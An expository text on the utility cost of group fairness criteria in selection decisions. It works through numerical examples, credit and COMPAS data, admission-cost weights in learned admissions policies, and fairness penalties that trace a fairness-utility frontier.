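Without a requirement, the true positive rates are 87.5% in group A and 75% in group B. To equalize them with the smallest possible loss, the selector rejects 140 of the 200 people in group A who score 0.5, chosen at random. This lowers group A's rate to 75%, and the selector loses 14. The selector could instead raise group B's rate to 87.5% by accepting about 183 people who score 0.3, but would then lose 18.3.

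So the best rule under equality of opportunity doesn't help group B. It rejects 140 people from group A, 70 of them qualified, and selects nobody in their place. This weakens the argument that the criterion moves the burden of uncertainty from applicants to the selector, because the selector loses 14 while those 70 qualified applicants lose their places.

Under demographic parity the selector has two equally good options. It can reject all 200 people in group A who score 0.5, or accept 200 of the 300 people in group B who score 0.3. Each option lowers the selector's utility by 20, as does any mixture of the two that equalizes selection rates. They tie because c = 0.4 is halfway between 0.3 and 0.5, and a slightly higher c would make the first option better. Under the first option, 100 qualified people in group A lose places, while under the second, 60 qualified and 140 unqualified people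 in group B gain them. A regulator who wanted the second result would have to require more than equal selection rates.

Equalized odds costs only about 1 more than equality of opportunity. The selector accepts 45% of the people in group A who score 0.5. In group B it accepts everyone who scores 0.5 and 13% of those who score 0.3. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 77.6% and a false positive rate of 35.1%. The extra cost is small because the score is about equally informative in the two groups, so their ROC curves are close together.

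### The credit-score study

The differences were much larger with real credit scores. Hardt and colleagues applied their method to 301,536 American scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people. They imagined a lender that profits from lending to people whose chance of not defaulting is above 82% (c = 0.82). This lender loses about 4.6 times as much by accepting a defaulter as by rejecting someone who would not default.

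| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cutoff for each group | 100% |
| One cutoff for everyone (race-blind) | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The most profitable rule sets each group's cutoff at the score where 82% of that group do not default. It earns slightly more than the race-blind rule because default rates at a given score differed slightly between groups.

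Equality of opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit, compared with 30.2% for demographic parity. The cutoffs under equality of opportunity lay between the most profitable ones and those for demographic parity. Among people who would not default, Black applicants had a much harder time getting loans than white or Asian applicants under the race-blind rule, but an easier time under demographic parity.

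Equalized odds cost 19.8%, more than twice as much as equality of opportunity, because the scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups and the lender could not use its better information about white applicants. The rule was also more cautious, so people in every group who would not default found it slightly harder to get a loan.

These percentages describe one dataset and one imaginary lender, and there are several reasons not to expect them elsewhere:

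- **The outcome.** Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account, which is far more common than default on a given new loan, because this showed the differences between the criteria more clearly. A lender concerned with new loans would face different base rates and have different cutoffs.
- **The break-even point.** The 82% comes from a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, not from any lender's accounts. Hardt and colleagues plotted profits for a range of break-even points, and the shares change along it.
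- **The groups.** The cost depends on how large each group is, how its scores are distributed and how well they predict. All of these can change, and the scores date from 2003.

Even the ranking of the criteria by lost utility is not guaranteed to hold. In the five-score example, equality of opportunity keeps 96% of the maximum utility and demographic parity keeps 94%, so demographic parity loses about 1.4 times as much as equality of opportunity, compared with four times in the credit data. Equalized odds lost far more than equality of opportunity in the credit data but loses almost the same amount in this example.

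### When equality of opportunity leaves only a trivial rule

In some populations, the most accurate rule that meets equality of opportunity does not use the applications at all. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Non-trivial Accuracy in Presence of Fairness Constraints*, call a rule trivial if it is no more accurate than accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, whichever is more accurate. Maximizing accuracy is the same as maximizing utility with c = 0.5.

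One of their examples, scaled up to 800 applicants, has two groups of 400. In the first group, 300 people have a 45% chance of being qualified and 100 have a 75% chance. In the second, 200 have a 75% chance and 200 have an 80% chance. Accepting everyone is right 65% of the time. Rejecting the 300 people with a 45% chance raises accuracy to 68.75%, but it lowers the first group's true positive rate to 36% while the second group's stays at 100%.

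The best rule that meets equality of opportunity is to accept everyone. Rejecting 100 of the people with a 45% chance of being qualified adds 10 correct decisions, but it also lowers the first group's true positive rate. To lower the second group's rate equally, the selector has to reject about 89 of its members, all of whom are more likely than not to be qualified, and this loses about 44 correct decisions. Any compromise of this kind loses more correct decisions than it adds.

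In this example, the selector loses less than four percentage points of accuracy by using a trivial rule. An earlier version of the paper, *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021), proves that some fair rule is more accurate than a trivial one if each group contains some people with a chance above 50% and some with a chance below 50%. The second group in the example has nobody below 50%. Most real groups of applicants probably meet the condition, but the gain in accuracy may be very small.

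The conflict arises only when people with identical features can have different outcomes, as they nearly always can in lending or hiring. Otherwise, the most accurate rule makes no errors and so satisfies equality of opportunity.

### When predictive parity favours the lowest scorers

Under the criteria discussed so far, the best rule never prefers a weaker applicant to a stronger one in the same group. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) show that it can do so under predictive parity, which requires equal precision across groups. The best rule still uses a cutoff for each group, but in one group it may select everyone below the cutoff and reject everyone above it.

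The simulated bank earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default. The larger group has 20,000 people, 39% of whom would repay, and the smaller has 2,000, 60% of whom would. With a common cutoff at 0.3, 51% of borrowers in the larger group repay, compared with 63% in the smaller group. The best rule under predictive parity accepts people in the larger group who score at least 0.37. In the smaller group, it accepts everyone who scores up to 0.84 and rejects the applicants most likely to repay. Under this rule, 56% of borrowers in each group repay.

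The bank does this because raising precision in the larger group would mean giving up many profitable loans, so it prefers to lower precision in the smaller group. Accepting everyone in the smaller group gives a precision of 60%, so the bank can get down to 56% only by rejecting good borrowers. At a fixed precision the average profit per loan is also fixed, so the bank wants to make as many loans as possible. It reaches 56% with the fewest rejections by rejecting the people most likely to repay. Baumann and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever the target precision is below a group's base rate. When they made the two groups equal in size, the best rule used ordinary cutoffs.

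Predictive parity can also work against the disadvantaged group without any reversal. In the five-score example at c = 0.4, the selector equalizes precision with the least loss of utility by lowering group A's from 70% to group B's 66%. To do this, it accepts 78 people in group A who score 0.3 and rejects everyone in group B with the same score. This gives more places to group A, which already had more than group B, and yields a utility of 332, higher than under any of the other criteria.

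Baumann and colleagues found something similar in the COMPAS data. They assumed that releasing someone who reoffends is ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule was to detain every defendant whose risk of reoffending was above 15%. Under predictive parity, the cutoff rose to 27% for white defendants and fell to 5% for all others, so the court would detain nearly everyone who was not white.

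### How better information changes the cost

Garg, Kim and Reingold argue that the loss from imposing a fairness criterion often comes from knowing too little about some group. They study refinements, which are calibrated scores that separate people who used to share a score while keeping their average the same. For example, suppose 300 people in group B score 0.3, and 90 of them are qualified. If new data let the selector separate them into 100 people with a 70% chance of being qualified and 200 with a 10% chance, the average would still be 30%, but the selector could now find the 100 stronger applicants.

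They prove that if a selector refines its score for each group and selects the same share of people as before, the true positive rate and precision cannot fall and the false positive rate cannot rise. So the highest utility available under demographic parity, equality of opportunity or equal false positive rates cannot fall either. They measure the cost of fairness against the best utility achievable with ideal scores and no fairness requirement. Refining the score does not change that benchmark, so it cannot raise the cost.

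A selector may care more about the difference between what it earns with and without the requirement when it uses the same score. Refining the score can widen that gap. The table applies two refinements to the five-score example at c = 0.4. One is the refinement for group B just described. The other splits the 200 people in group A who score 0.3 into 50 with a 90% chance and 150 with a 10% chance.

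| Score | No requirement | Equality of opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 340 | 326 | 320 |
| Refined for group B | 370 | 367 | 360 |
| Refined for group A | 365 | 341 | 340 |

Both refinements raise utility in every column, as the theorem implies. Better information about group B also cuts the gap between the first two columns from 14 to 3, because the selector would then accept more qualified people from that group even without a fairness constraint. Better information about group A widens the gap from 14 to 24, because an unconstrained selector would use it to find more good applicants in that group, raising group A's true positive rate to 96% while group B's stayed at 75%. A selector that wants to lose less utility to a fairness constraint should therefore learn more about the group whose qualified members it now overlooks.

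The new information also has to concern people near the cutoff. Garg, Kim and Reingold compare two calibrated scores for the same population, half of whom are qualified. The first gives 60% of people a score of 1/3 and the rest 3/4. The second gives a quarter of people, none of whom are qualified, a score of 0 and the rest 2/3. The second is more informative overall because it identifies that quarter with certainty. But a selector with c = 0.7 can use only the first, since nobody reaches 0.7 on the second.

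A common cutoff can produce extreme results when scores are more informative for one group than for another. Suppose a lender knows exactly who will repay in group A but gives everyone in group B a score of 0.5. The scores are calibrated in both groups. With a cutoff of 0.7, the lender accepts everyone in group A who would repay and nobody in group B, even though half of group B would repay. Lowering the cutoff for group B would not help the lender choose among its applicants.

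A selector could also create such a difference on purpose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release all white defendants and detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. One in five defendants reoffends in each group. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organization has done this deliberately, but carelessness could have the same effect. They therefore recommend examining how a score was built as well as the decisions it leads to.

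## How a cost on each admission moves a learned policy

### The price of a place

The cost weight c is the amount a selector subtracts from utility for each person admitted. It is also the best cutoff when there is no fairness requirement. The amount is the same for everyone selected, and the utility formula does not include group membership. Raising c means selecting fewer, stronger applicants. Any effect on fairness depends on which applicants are close to the cutoff.

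Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that each c matches one selection rate, because the last person selected under the best rule has a chance of exactly c of being qualified. With only five possible scores, many people tie, so any c between 0.3 and 0.5 leads the selector to fill the same 1,200 places. The selector would give one more place to someone who scores 0.3, and with one fewer it would reject someone who scores 0.5, so a place is worth between 0.3 and 0.5 of a qualified person.

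### Raising the cost in the five-score example

The table shows the selector's best rule at four costs, and what it would lose by adding a fairness requirement at each.

| | c = 0.2 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score selected | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| People selected from A and B | 900 and 800 | 700 and 500 | 500 and 300 | 200 and 100 |
| Gap in selection rates (points) | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
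| B's selection rate divided by A's | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Gap in true positive rates (points) | 2.8 | 12.5 | 17.4 | 11.7 |
| Utility with no requirement | 630 | 340 | 140 | 30 |
| Utility lost under demographic parity | 10 (1.6%) | 20 (5.9%) | 20 (14.3%) | 10 (33%) |
| Utility lost under equality of opportunity | 5.2 (0.8%) | 14 (4.1%) | 13.9 (9.9%) | 7.3 (24%) |

Both gaps rise and then fall as c increases. The selector admits everyone when c is zero and nobody when c is high enough, and both gaps are zero in either case, so they must eventually fall.

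The ratio of selection rates gets worse at every step because each rise in the cutoff removes the remaining score at which group B's share of people is largest. Group A has half as many people as group B at a score of 0.1 but twice as many at 0.9. In a population where group B had more people than group A at 0.9, a high enough cost would turn the ratio in group B's favour.

Raising c from 0.6 to 0.8 thus halves the gap in selection rates but worsens their ratio, so whether an analyst records an improvement depends on which measure they report. The ratio of rejection rates moves closer to parity as c rises from 0.2 to 0.8. At c = 0.2, applicants from group B are twice as likely to be rejected as those from group A (20% and 10%), but at c = 0.8 they are only 1.125 times as likely (90% and 80%). The ratio of rejection rates seems more informative when nearly everyone gets in and rejection is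 a serious loss, and the ratio of selection rates seems more informative when places are scarce.

The percentages in the last two rows can also mislead. The utility lost under demographic parity follows the gap in selection rates, at 10, 20, 20 and 10, while total utility falls from 630 to 30. At c = 0.8 the selector takes only 300 people, each worth just 0.1 more than the place costs. The loss of 10 is a third of the utility at that cost mainly because the total is so small.

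### Fixed places and priced places

Once there is a fairness requirement, a cost on each admission leads to a different policy than a fixed number of places does. At c = 0.4, the selector's best way to meet equality of opportunity is to reject 140 people from group A and leave their places empty. If the selector must instead fill exactly 1,200 places, it rejects about 79 people in group A who score 0.5 and accepts about 79 people in group B who score 0.3, which gives both groups a true positive rate of 80.4%. The selector then admits 16 fewer qualified people than it would without the requirement, but group B gains every place that group A loses.

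A small change in the cost can make a similar difference. At c = 0.38, the best rule under equality of opportunity rejects nobody from group A and accepts 183 more people from group B. If a university lowered its estimate of the cost per student from 0.40 to 0.38, its unconstrained policy would still select the same 1,200 people, but its policy under equality of opportunity would switch from taking places away from group A to adding places for group B.

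Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, argue that leaving places unused to achieve equality is a form of levelling down. They also prove that a selector who uses a fixed number of places to help the worst-off group as much as possible will treat the groups equally. If one group still had a lower true positive rate, the selector could raise that rate by giving the group a place from a better-off one. The argument works for any harm that decreases as a group gets more places.

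They then measured how much each fairness constraint lowered precision on six datasets, at every selection rate from 1% to 100%. At each rate they compared rules that select the same number of people, so any loss came from selecting different people, not more or fewer. Averaged over all rates, demographic parity lowered precision by 0.1 to 6.9 percentage points, and equality of opportunity by 0 to 1.4. The loss was larger under demographic parity on all six datasets.

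The loss also depends on the number of places, which these averages don't show. It was highest at low selection rates in four of the datasets, at medium rates in one and at high rates in the other. Goethals and colleagues explain that the loss usually shrinks at the extremes because there are few people to swap out when places are few, and few left to swap in when nearly everyone gets a place. The loss in the overall true positive rate cannot exceed the share of people swapped divided by the base rate.

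Demographic parity can reduce precision more when places are scarce, because a few bad swaps matter more when the selector takes few people. In the five-score example, suppose the selector keeps the number of places from each column of the table above and fills them all under demographic parity. As places become scarcer across the columns, precision falls by 0.6, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.3 points. The share of all qualified people who get a place falls by 1, 2, 2 and 1 points, so that loss does not keep growing with scarcity.

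### Scarce places and unequal information

Goethals and colleagues also altered an American income dataset to see what affects the cost of fairness. When they added random noise to everyone's features, the cost fell, because the model had less of an advantage to lose. When they added noise only to the disadvantaged group's features, the cost rose, and faster for equality of opportunity than for demographic parity.

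Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study this problem when places are strictly limited. They show that equality of opportunity can then be the stricter of the two criteria, and that the loss it causes has no upper limit. In an extreme example, each group has 1,000 applicants, 100 of them qualified, and the selector has 100 places. The selector knows exactly who is qualified in group A but knows nothing about individuals in group B, so it gives everyone in group B a score of 0.1.

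| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Qualified people selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Equality of opportunity | 9 | 91 | 18 |

To reach one qualified person in group B, the selector has to accept ten people at random. Equality of opportunity therefore gives 91% of the places to group B, about which the selector knows nothing, and the number of qualified people selected falls to less than a fifth of what it would be without the constraint. If only 1% of each group were qualified and there were ten places, it would fall to about a fiftieth. With two groups of equal size, demographic parity can never cut the number by more than half, because the selector can still fill half the places with the best candidates from the group it would have favoured.

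If each admission has a cost of c = 0.4, a qualified person in group A is worth 0.6 and a random person in group B is worth −0.3. Equality of opportunity requires the selector to take ten people from group B for each person from group A, for a net loss of 2.4, so the best rule is to select nobody. Under demographic parity, the selector would take 100 people from each group, for a utility of 30, compared with 60 without a requirement.

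Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a milder version of equality of opportunity that counts only the qualified people the selector could take by giving their group every place. In the example, that is 100 people in group A and ten in group B. Taking 50 people from each group includes half of those counted in each, for a total of 55 qualified people, as under demographic parity. They prove that the loss is bounded under this version and under a version of proportional fairness, a rule from economics that maximizes the product of the groups' benefits. The latter also splits the places equally here.

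The milder version loses much of the original's appeal. A qualified person in group B has a 5% chance of a place, compared with 50% in group A, only because the selector knows less about group B. Hardt and colleagues wanted the selector to bear the burden of that ignorance. But when places are very scarce, putting that burden on the selector means that most places go to unqualified people.

### When one admission changes the value of another

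In all these examples an applicant is worth the same whoever else gets in. That is often unrealistic. A department may want some students who are good at each subject, and its fiftieth strong mathematician may add less than its first. Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection*, measure what a person adds in such cases by the expected marginal contribution:

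EMC(i) = Σ π(a) × [U(a + i) − U(a)]

Here a is a set of people the policy might select, π(a) is the probability that it selects exactly that set, and U(a + i) is the utility after adding person i to it. The sum runs over all possible sets. Sets that already include i contribute zero, because adding i changes nothing.

A person's contribution therefore depends on both the person and the policy. In the paper's example, an engineering team of Alice and Bob is worth 2, a team of Alice and Carlos or of Carlos and David is worth 1, and any other team is worth 0. Under a policy that treats all four people alike, Bob and Carlos each have an expected contribution of zero. If the policy never picks David without Alice, Bob's contribution rises to 1/12 and Carlos's falls to −1/12, because Bob works best with Alice, while Carlos can no longer form a team with only David.

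Kleine Buening and colleagues applied this to university admissions with a utility that rewards balanced results in three courses. It adds up the admitted students' results in each course, takes the logarithm of each total, adds the three logarithms, and subtracts c for every student admitted:

U = log(total in course 1) + log(total in course 2) + log(total in course 3) − c × (number admitted)

Because of the logarithm, each additional student adds less value. If all applicants are alike, the nth student adds 3 × log(n / (n − 1)), which is about 3/n. The university should stop admitting students when this gain falls below c, so the best number to admit is about 3/c.

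| Cost per student (c) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of similar students | 3,000 | 300 | 60 | 38 | 30 |

With this utility, setting c fixes the number of places rather than the share of applicants admitted. If twice as many similar people apply, the university still admits 30 of them at c = 0.1, so the admission rate halves. In the five-score example, doubling the applicants would double the admissions, because each person above the cutoff is worth selecting regardless of the others.

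Kleine Buening and colleagues set c at 0.05 and used data on Norwegian applications and exams from 2017 to 2020 for one five-year master's programme. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done, so they built a simulator from the data. They generated 5,000 simulated past students to train a prediction model, then used several methods to select from 200 new applicants.

Methods that could set a separate admission probability for each applicant achieved much higher utility than a policy that applied the same weights on school grades to everyone. The common weights often ranked one applicant above another who would have contributed more. Kleine Buening and colleagues then required the selection rates of men and women to be within 10 percentage points of each other, which lowered utility for every method except a lottery. However, the results are averages of only five runs, and one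 of the methods was not designed for such requirements.

### Training a policy by trial and error

Later experiments, on a simulator built from the same Norwegian data, varied c to see how two kinds of learned policy respond. A logistic policy, like the one with common weights in the earlier study, multiplies each of an applicant's features by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of admission. A neural network policy first passes the features through two intermediate layers, so it can respond to combinations of features that a weighted sum would miss.

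Both policies learn by policy gradient, a method that Kleine Buening and colleagues had also used. It repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of simulated applicants and calculate each one's current probability of admission.
2. Draw several complete sets of admission decisions at random, using those probabilities.
3. Predict the admitted students' results and calculate the utility of each set.
4. Adjust the policy so that the sets with higher utility become more likely.

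For a logistic policy, the adjustment to the weight on feature k is proportional to the average, over all the sets drawn, of

U(a) × Σ x(i, k) × (a(i) − π(i))

where x(i, k) is applicant i's value on feature k, π(i) is the current probability of admission, and a(i) is 1 if the draw admitted the applicant and 0 if it did not. For an applicant with a 60% chance, the last bracket is 0.4 when the draw admits them and −0.6 when it does not. Over many draws, the probability rises if the sets that include the applicant tend to have higher utility than those that leave them out.

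Each admission subtracts a cost c from U(a). Suppose a draw has already admitted 50 similar students. Admitting one more adds 3 × log(51/50), or 0.059, before the cost. At c = 0.001, the net gain is 0.058, so training raises the probability of admitting that student. At c = 0.1, there is a net loss of 0.041, so training lowers it. The calculation uses the applicant's group only if group is among the features.

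In the first set of experiments, the policy faced a fixed population of applicants. The table shows the share it admitted after training.

| Policy | c = 0.001 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 80.2% | 78.3% |
| Neural network | 85.3% | 65.7% |

Raising the cost of each admission a hundredfold, from c = 0.001 to c = 0.1, lowered the logistic policy's admission rate by only 2 percentage points and the neural network's by about 20. Both drops are far smaller than the ones that would maximize this utility. At c = 0.1, the best number of similar students to admit is about 30, so an admission rate of 65.7% would be optimal only for a pool of about 46 applicants. At c = 0.001, the best policy would admit everyone in a pool of up to 3,000.

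Admitting too many people can make utility negative. In a pool of 200 similar applicants with results of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, admitting 30 would give a utility of 5.7 at c = 0.1, while admitting 156 (78%) would give −2.0. Over-admission is probably why the logistic policy started with negative utility at the higher cost and improved slowly. Form and training limit how far a learned policy responds to c, so its admission rate is a poor guide to the rate the cost would justify.

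### Updating the policy every year

The second set of experiments simulated an admissions office that revises its policy each year and sees results only for the students it admitted. In the first year, the office admits everyone whose predicted average grade is above a fixed threshold. It then uses the records of all applicants to update its model of who applies, and the admitted students' results to update its model of how well applicants would do. Finally, it trains a new policy on applicants generated from these models and uses that policy the next year.

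An office that learns only from people it admits may never discover that it is wrong about the people it rejects. To address this, the office uses Thompson sampling. Each year it draws one prediction model at random from those that fit the data reasonably well, and trains its policy as if that model were true. While the office has little data, the plausible models differ widely, so it admits different kinds of applicants. As data accumulate, the models converge and the policy settles.

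At a cost per admission of c = 0.001, both the logistic policy and the neural network quickly reached a utility above 12 and admitted about 50–55% of applicants. At c = 0.1, the neural network became more selective each year. By the tenth year it admitted fewer than 20%, and its utility was still rising. The logistic policy's utility stayed near zero or below. The neural network came much closer to the best number of admissions when it was updated yearly than when it was trained on a fixed population.

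The researchers also tested how much the updating mattered:

- **Less frequent updates.** The neural network still performed well at c = 0.01 when the office updated it only every two or three years, while the logistic policy's utility dropped sharply in some years. With five or six years between updates, the neural network's performance also began to deteriorate.
- **No updates.** At c = 0.001, policies that the office trained once and never changed did about as well as those it updated. At c = 0.1, only the updated neural network kept improving.
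- **A fixed grade threshold.** This rule did not improve at either cost. A later comparison used c = 0.08, because several of the simpler policies admitted almost nobody at c = 0.1.

The simulator makes learning easier than it would be in a real university. It generates grades from a linear model of the applicant's features, and the office also predicts grades with a linear model, so results from admitted students are a reliable guide to how similar rejected applicants would have done. In reality, an admissions officer may admit a student with weak prior grades because of an impressive interview that the data do not record, and the model would then wrongly predict that other applicants with weak prior grades would do equally well.

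In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues had already argued that training a predictor only on the available outcomes is worse for both fairness and utility. They proposed learning the decision policy directly, taking into account which outcomes each decision will reveal. Their method maximizes utility under a fairness constraint. The Norwegian experiments also address missing outcomes, but they maximize utility without a fairness constraint.

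### How much the fairness results show

The researchers measured violations of demographic parity and equality of opportunity after training, without using either to train the policy. On a fixed population, the violations fell as the number of applicants in each training batch grew. They reached zero at about 100 applicants for the neural network, but approached zero only above 200 for the logistic policy. The researchers attribute this difference to more flexible policies adapting faster.

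Some of this fall may be due to chance. Suppose a policy admits 80% of both groups on average, and a batch contains ten people from each. The two admission rates will typically differ by about 14 points by chance. With 100 people from each group, the typical difference is under 5 points. If violations were measured within each batch, larger batches would have shown smaller gaps even if the policy had not changed.

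With yearly updates, the sum of the neural network's two violations varied in the early years and then fell close to zero, while the logistic policy's sum stayed low with small fluctuations. This is good evidence that maximizing utility does not always create large gaps. But the comparison covers only c = 0.001, when the policies admitted about half of all applicants. There is no comparable result for c = 0.1, when the neural network admitted fewer than a fifth and the scores of the strongest applicants mattered most.

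Small gaps may also reflect the applicants more than the policy. If two groups have the same distribution of scores, a common cutoff produces no gap, whatever the cost per admission. The earlier experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues suggests that the groups differed, because utility fell when men's and women's rates had to be within 10 points of each other. Unless the methods trained less well under that requirement, the best unconstrained policy must have had a gap of more than 10 points. That experiment used c = 0.05, equivalent to about 60 places for 200 applicants, so the gap may well be larger when places are scarcer.

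To measure equality of opportunity, the researchers count an applicant as qualified if the applicant's expected marginal contribution is at least c, so raising c changes who counts as qualified as well as who gets in. At c = 0.001 nearly every applicant might qualify, and equality of opportunity would then be almost the same as demographic parity. At c = 0.1 only a few might qualify. A smaller gap at the higher cost could therefore mean that the policy treats the groups more equally, or only that the comparison covers different people.

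This definition may also count the cost twice. The utility already subtracts c for each person, so a positive contribution means that the applicant is worth more than the place. Suppose a policy decides about each applicant separately and admits a certain applicant with probability q. If g is what the applicant would add on average before the cost, then

EMC = (1 − q)(g − c)

The factor 1 − q appears because adding someone who is already in the set changes nothing. An applicant counts as qualified only if g is at least c + c/(1 − q), which is 3c for someone with a 50% chance of admission and 6c for someone with an 80% chance. An applicant whom the policy is certain to admit contributes zero and so never counts as qualified, however large g is.

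This problem gets worse as the policy improves. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that when a policy maximizes expected utility, nobody's expected marginal contribution is above zero, because otherwise the policy could raise utility by always admitting that person. With a threshold at c, a perfectly trained policy would therefore leave no qualified applicants to compare. Measuring contributions before subtracting the cost would avoid the double counting, but people certain to be admitted would still have a contribution of zero. Measuring what each person would add to the *other* people selected would avoid both problems.

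### Why changing the cost does not trace a frontier

The first version of the work, from August 2025, concluded that a low c gives high utility but may hurt fairness, and that a higher c improves fairness but reduces utility. The experiments compared only two costs and plotted the results against batch size, so they don't establish that changing c moves a policy along a fairness-utility frontier, the set of rules for which no other rule is both fairer and more useful. A later version drops the original conclusion and reports instead that policies trained for utility kept reasonable levels of fairness.

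Even a full range of costs would not have produced a frontier, because c is part of the definition of utility. In the five-score example, a selector chooses the same 1,200 people at c = 0.35 and c = 0.45, but utility falls from 400 to 280. A graph of fairness against utility would show this as a large loss of utility between two identical rules.

Comparing rules fairly requires valuing them all at the same cost. The table shows what the best rule for each of the four costs would be worth to a selector whose actual cost is 0.4. The last two rows show what that selector could achieve by limiting the gap directly.

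| Rule | Gap in selection rates (points) | Utility at c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for c = 0.2 | 10 | 290 |
| Best rule for c = 0.4 | 20 | 340 |
| Best rule for c = 0.6 | 20 | 300 |
| Best rule for c = 0.8 | 10 | 150 |
| Best rule with a gap of at most 10 points | 10 | 330 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 320 |

A selector who acted as if each place cost 0.8 would halve the gap but lose more than half of its utility. It could instead halve the gap and lose only 10 by rejecting 100 of the people in group A who score 0.5. It could even remove the gap and still do better than under the best rule for any of the other three costs. Changing c reduces the gap inefficiently because it moves the cutoff for both groups at once.

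Each value of the admission cost c has its own frontier between utility and fairness, and a policy trained only for utility aims for the point on that frontier where utility is highest. Raising c moves the policy towards the highest-utility point on another frontier. The Norwegian experiments show that a flexible policy can make this move by becoming more selective, but they include no rules that give up utility for fairness. Finding those rules requires holding c fixed and varying λ, the weight on the fairness penalty. The researchers name training with an explicit fairness constraint as the next step.

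## Penalising unfairness directly and tracing the frontier

A selector can put a price on unfairness itself by choosing the rule that maximizes

utility − λ × violation

The violation is a measure of unfairness, such as the gap in selection rates. For each unit of violation, the selector subtracts the fairness penalty weight λ from its utility. Raising λ makes the selector give up more utility for a smaller gap, but it doesn't change the cost weight c, so the frontier stays the same. The penalty weight can be a real charge, such as a regulator's fine, or just a setting in a training program.

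Raising λ from zero gives a series of rules that runs from the most useful to the fairest. Each lies on the fairness-utility frontier, since any rule that was both fairer and more useful would have higher utility after the unfairness penalty.

### How λ changes the cutoffs

In the five-score example each group has 1,000 applicants, so selecting one more person from group A widens the gap in selection rates by 0.1 percentage points. If λ is 1 per point, that selection adds 0.1 to the selector's penalty, and selecting someone from group B subtracts 0.1. With c = 0.4, the cutoffs become 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B.

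If the penalty is instead on the gap in true positive rates, selecting someone affects the gap only if that person is qualified, so the adjustment is proportional to the applicant's chance of being qualified. At λ = 1.12 per point, the cutoffs would be 0.5 for group A and 0.32 for group B. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that a selector who combines several fairness criteria adds a separate correction for each.

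### Linear and squared penalties

At c = 0.4, the best rule without a penalty has a gap of 20 points and a utility of 340. Closing the gap by one point means rejecting ten people from group A who score 0.5 or accepting ten from group B who score 0.3, and either change lowers utility by 1. If the penalty is λ times the gap, the selector changes nothing while λ is below 1 and removes the whole gap once λ is above 1.

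If the penalty is λ times the square of the gap, each further point of narrowing reduces the penalty by less than the one before. At a gap of g points, narrowing it slightly reduces the penalty by 2λg per point, so the selector stops where 2λg = 1, at a gap of 1/(2λ).

| λ | Gap under a linear penalty (points) | Gap under a squared penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 10 |
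| 0.5 | 20 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 |

Montaseri and Gohari (2024), in *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications*, prove that this difference is general. A penalty starts to reduce the gap when narrowing it slightly lowers the penalty by more than the selector loses from the least damaging change to the rule. It produces exact demographic parity only if closing the last small part of the gap lowers the penalty by at least as much as the selector loses from the most damaging change needed. Under a squared penalty, the benefit of narrowing the gap further shrinks to zero as the gap closes, so the gap approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it. The same problem arises if a regulator imposes no penalty up to some tolerated gap, since the selector then has no reason to go below it.

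They tested this on records of about 20,000 law students, treating students with a grade average of 3.0 or more as worth admitting. The linear penalty had no effect at low values of λ but produced exact parity at λ = 0.05. That value is of little use in other settings because it depends on measuring utility in grade points per applicant.

A regulator who does not know the selector's costs must choose between a linear fine, which may achieve nothing if it is slightly too low, and a squared fine, which reduces the gap at much lower values of λ but leaves some of it.

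### When a sweep misses rules

Suppose c is 0.36 and the selector may use only plain cutoffs, with no lotteries. Three rules are then on the frontier.

| Cutoffs for A and B | Selected from A and B | Gap (points) | Utility | Utility − 1.4 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 700 and 500 | 20 | 388 | 360 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 700 and 800 | 10 | 370 | 356 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 500 and 500 | 0 | 360 | 360 |

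No value of λ leads the selector to choose the rule with a gap of 10. The common cutoff does best below λ = 1.4, the rule with equal selection rates does best above it, and the two tie at 1.4. On a graph of utility against the gap, the rule with a gap of 10 lies below the straight line that joins the other two. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) explains that each λ corresponds to straight lines of one slope, and that the best rule is where the highest such line touches the frontier. For every λ, that highest line passes above the rule with a gap of 10.

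Randomising between rules fills the dent in the frontier, because the selection rates and utility of a mixture are averages of those of its parts. If the selector uses a cutoff of 0.5 for two-thirds of applicants in group B, chosen at random, and 0.3 for the rest, it selects 600 of them. The gap is then 10 points and the utility is 382, compared with 370 for the plain rule. If the selector reverses the proportions, it selects 700 people from each group for a utility of 376, compared with the 360 available from plain cutoffs. Mixing works well here because one rule favours group A and the other favours group B, so their gaps partly or wholly cancel.

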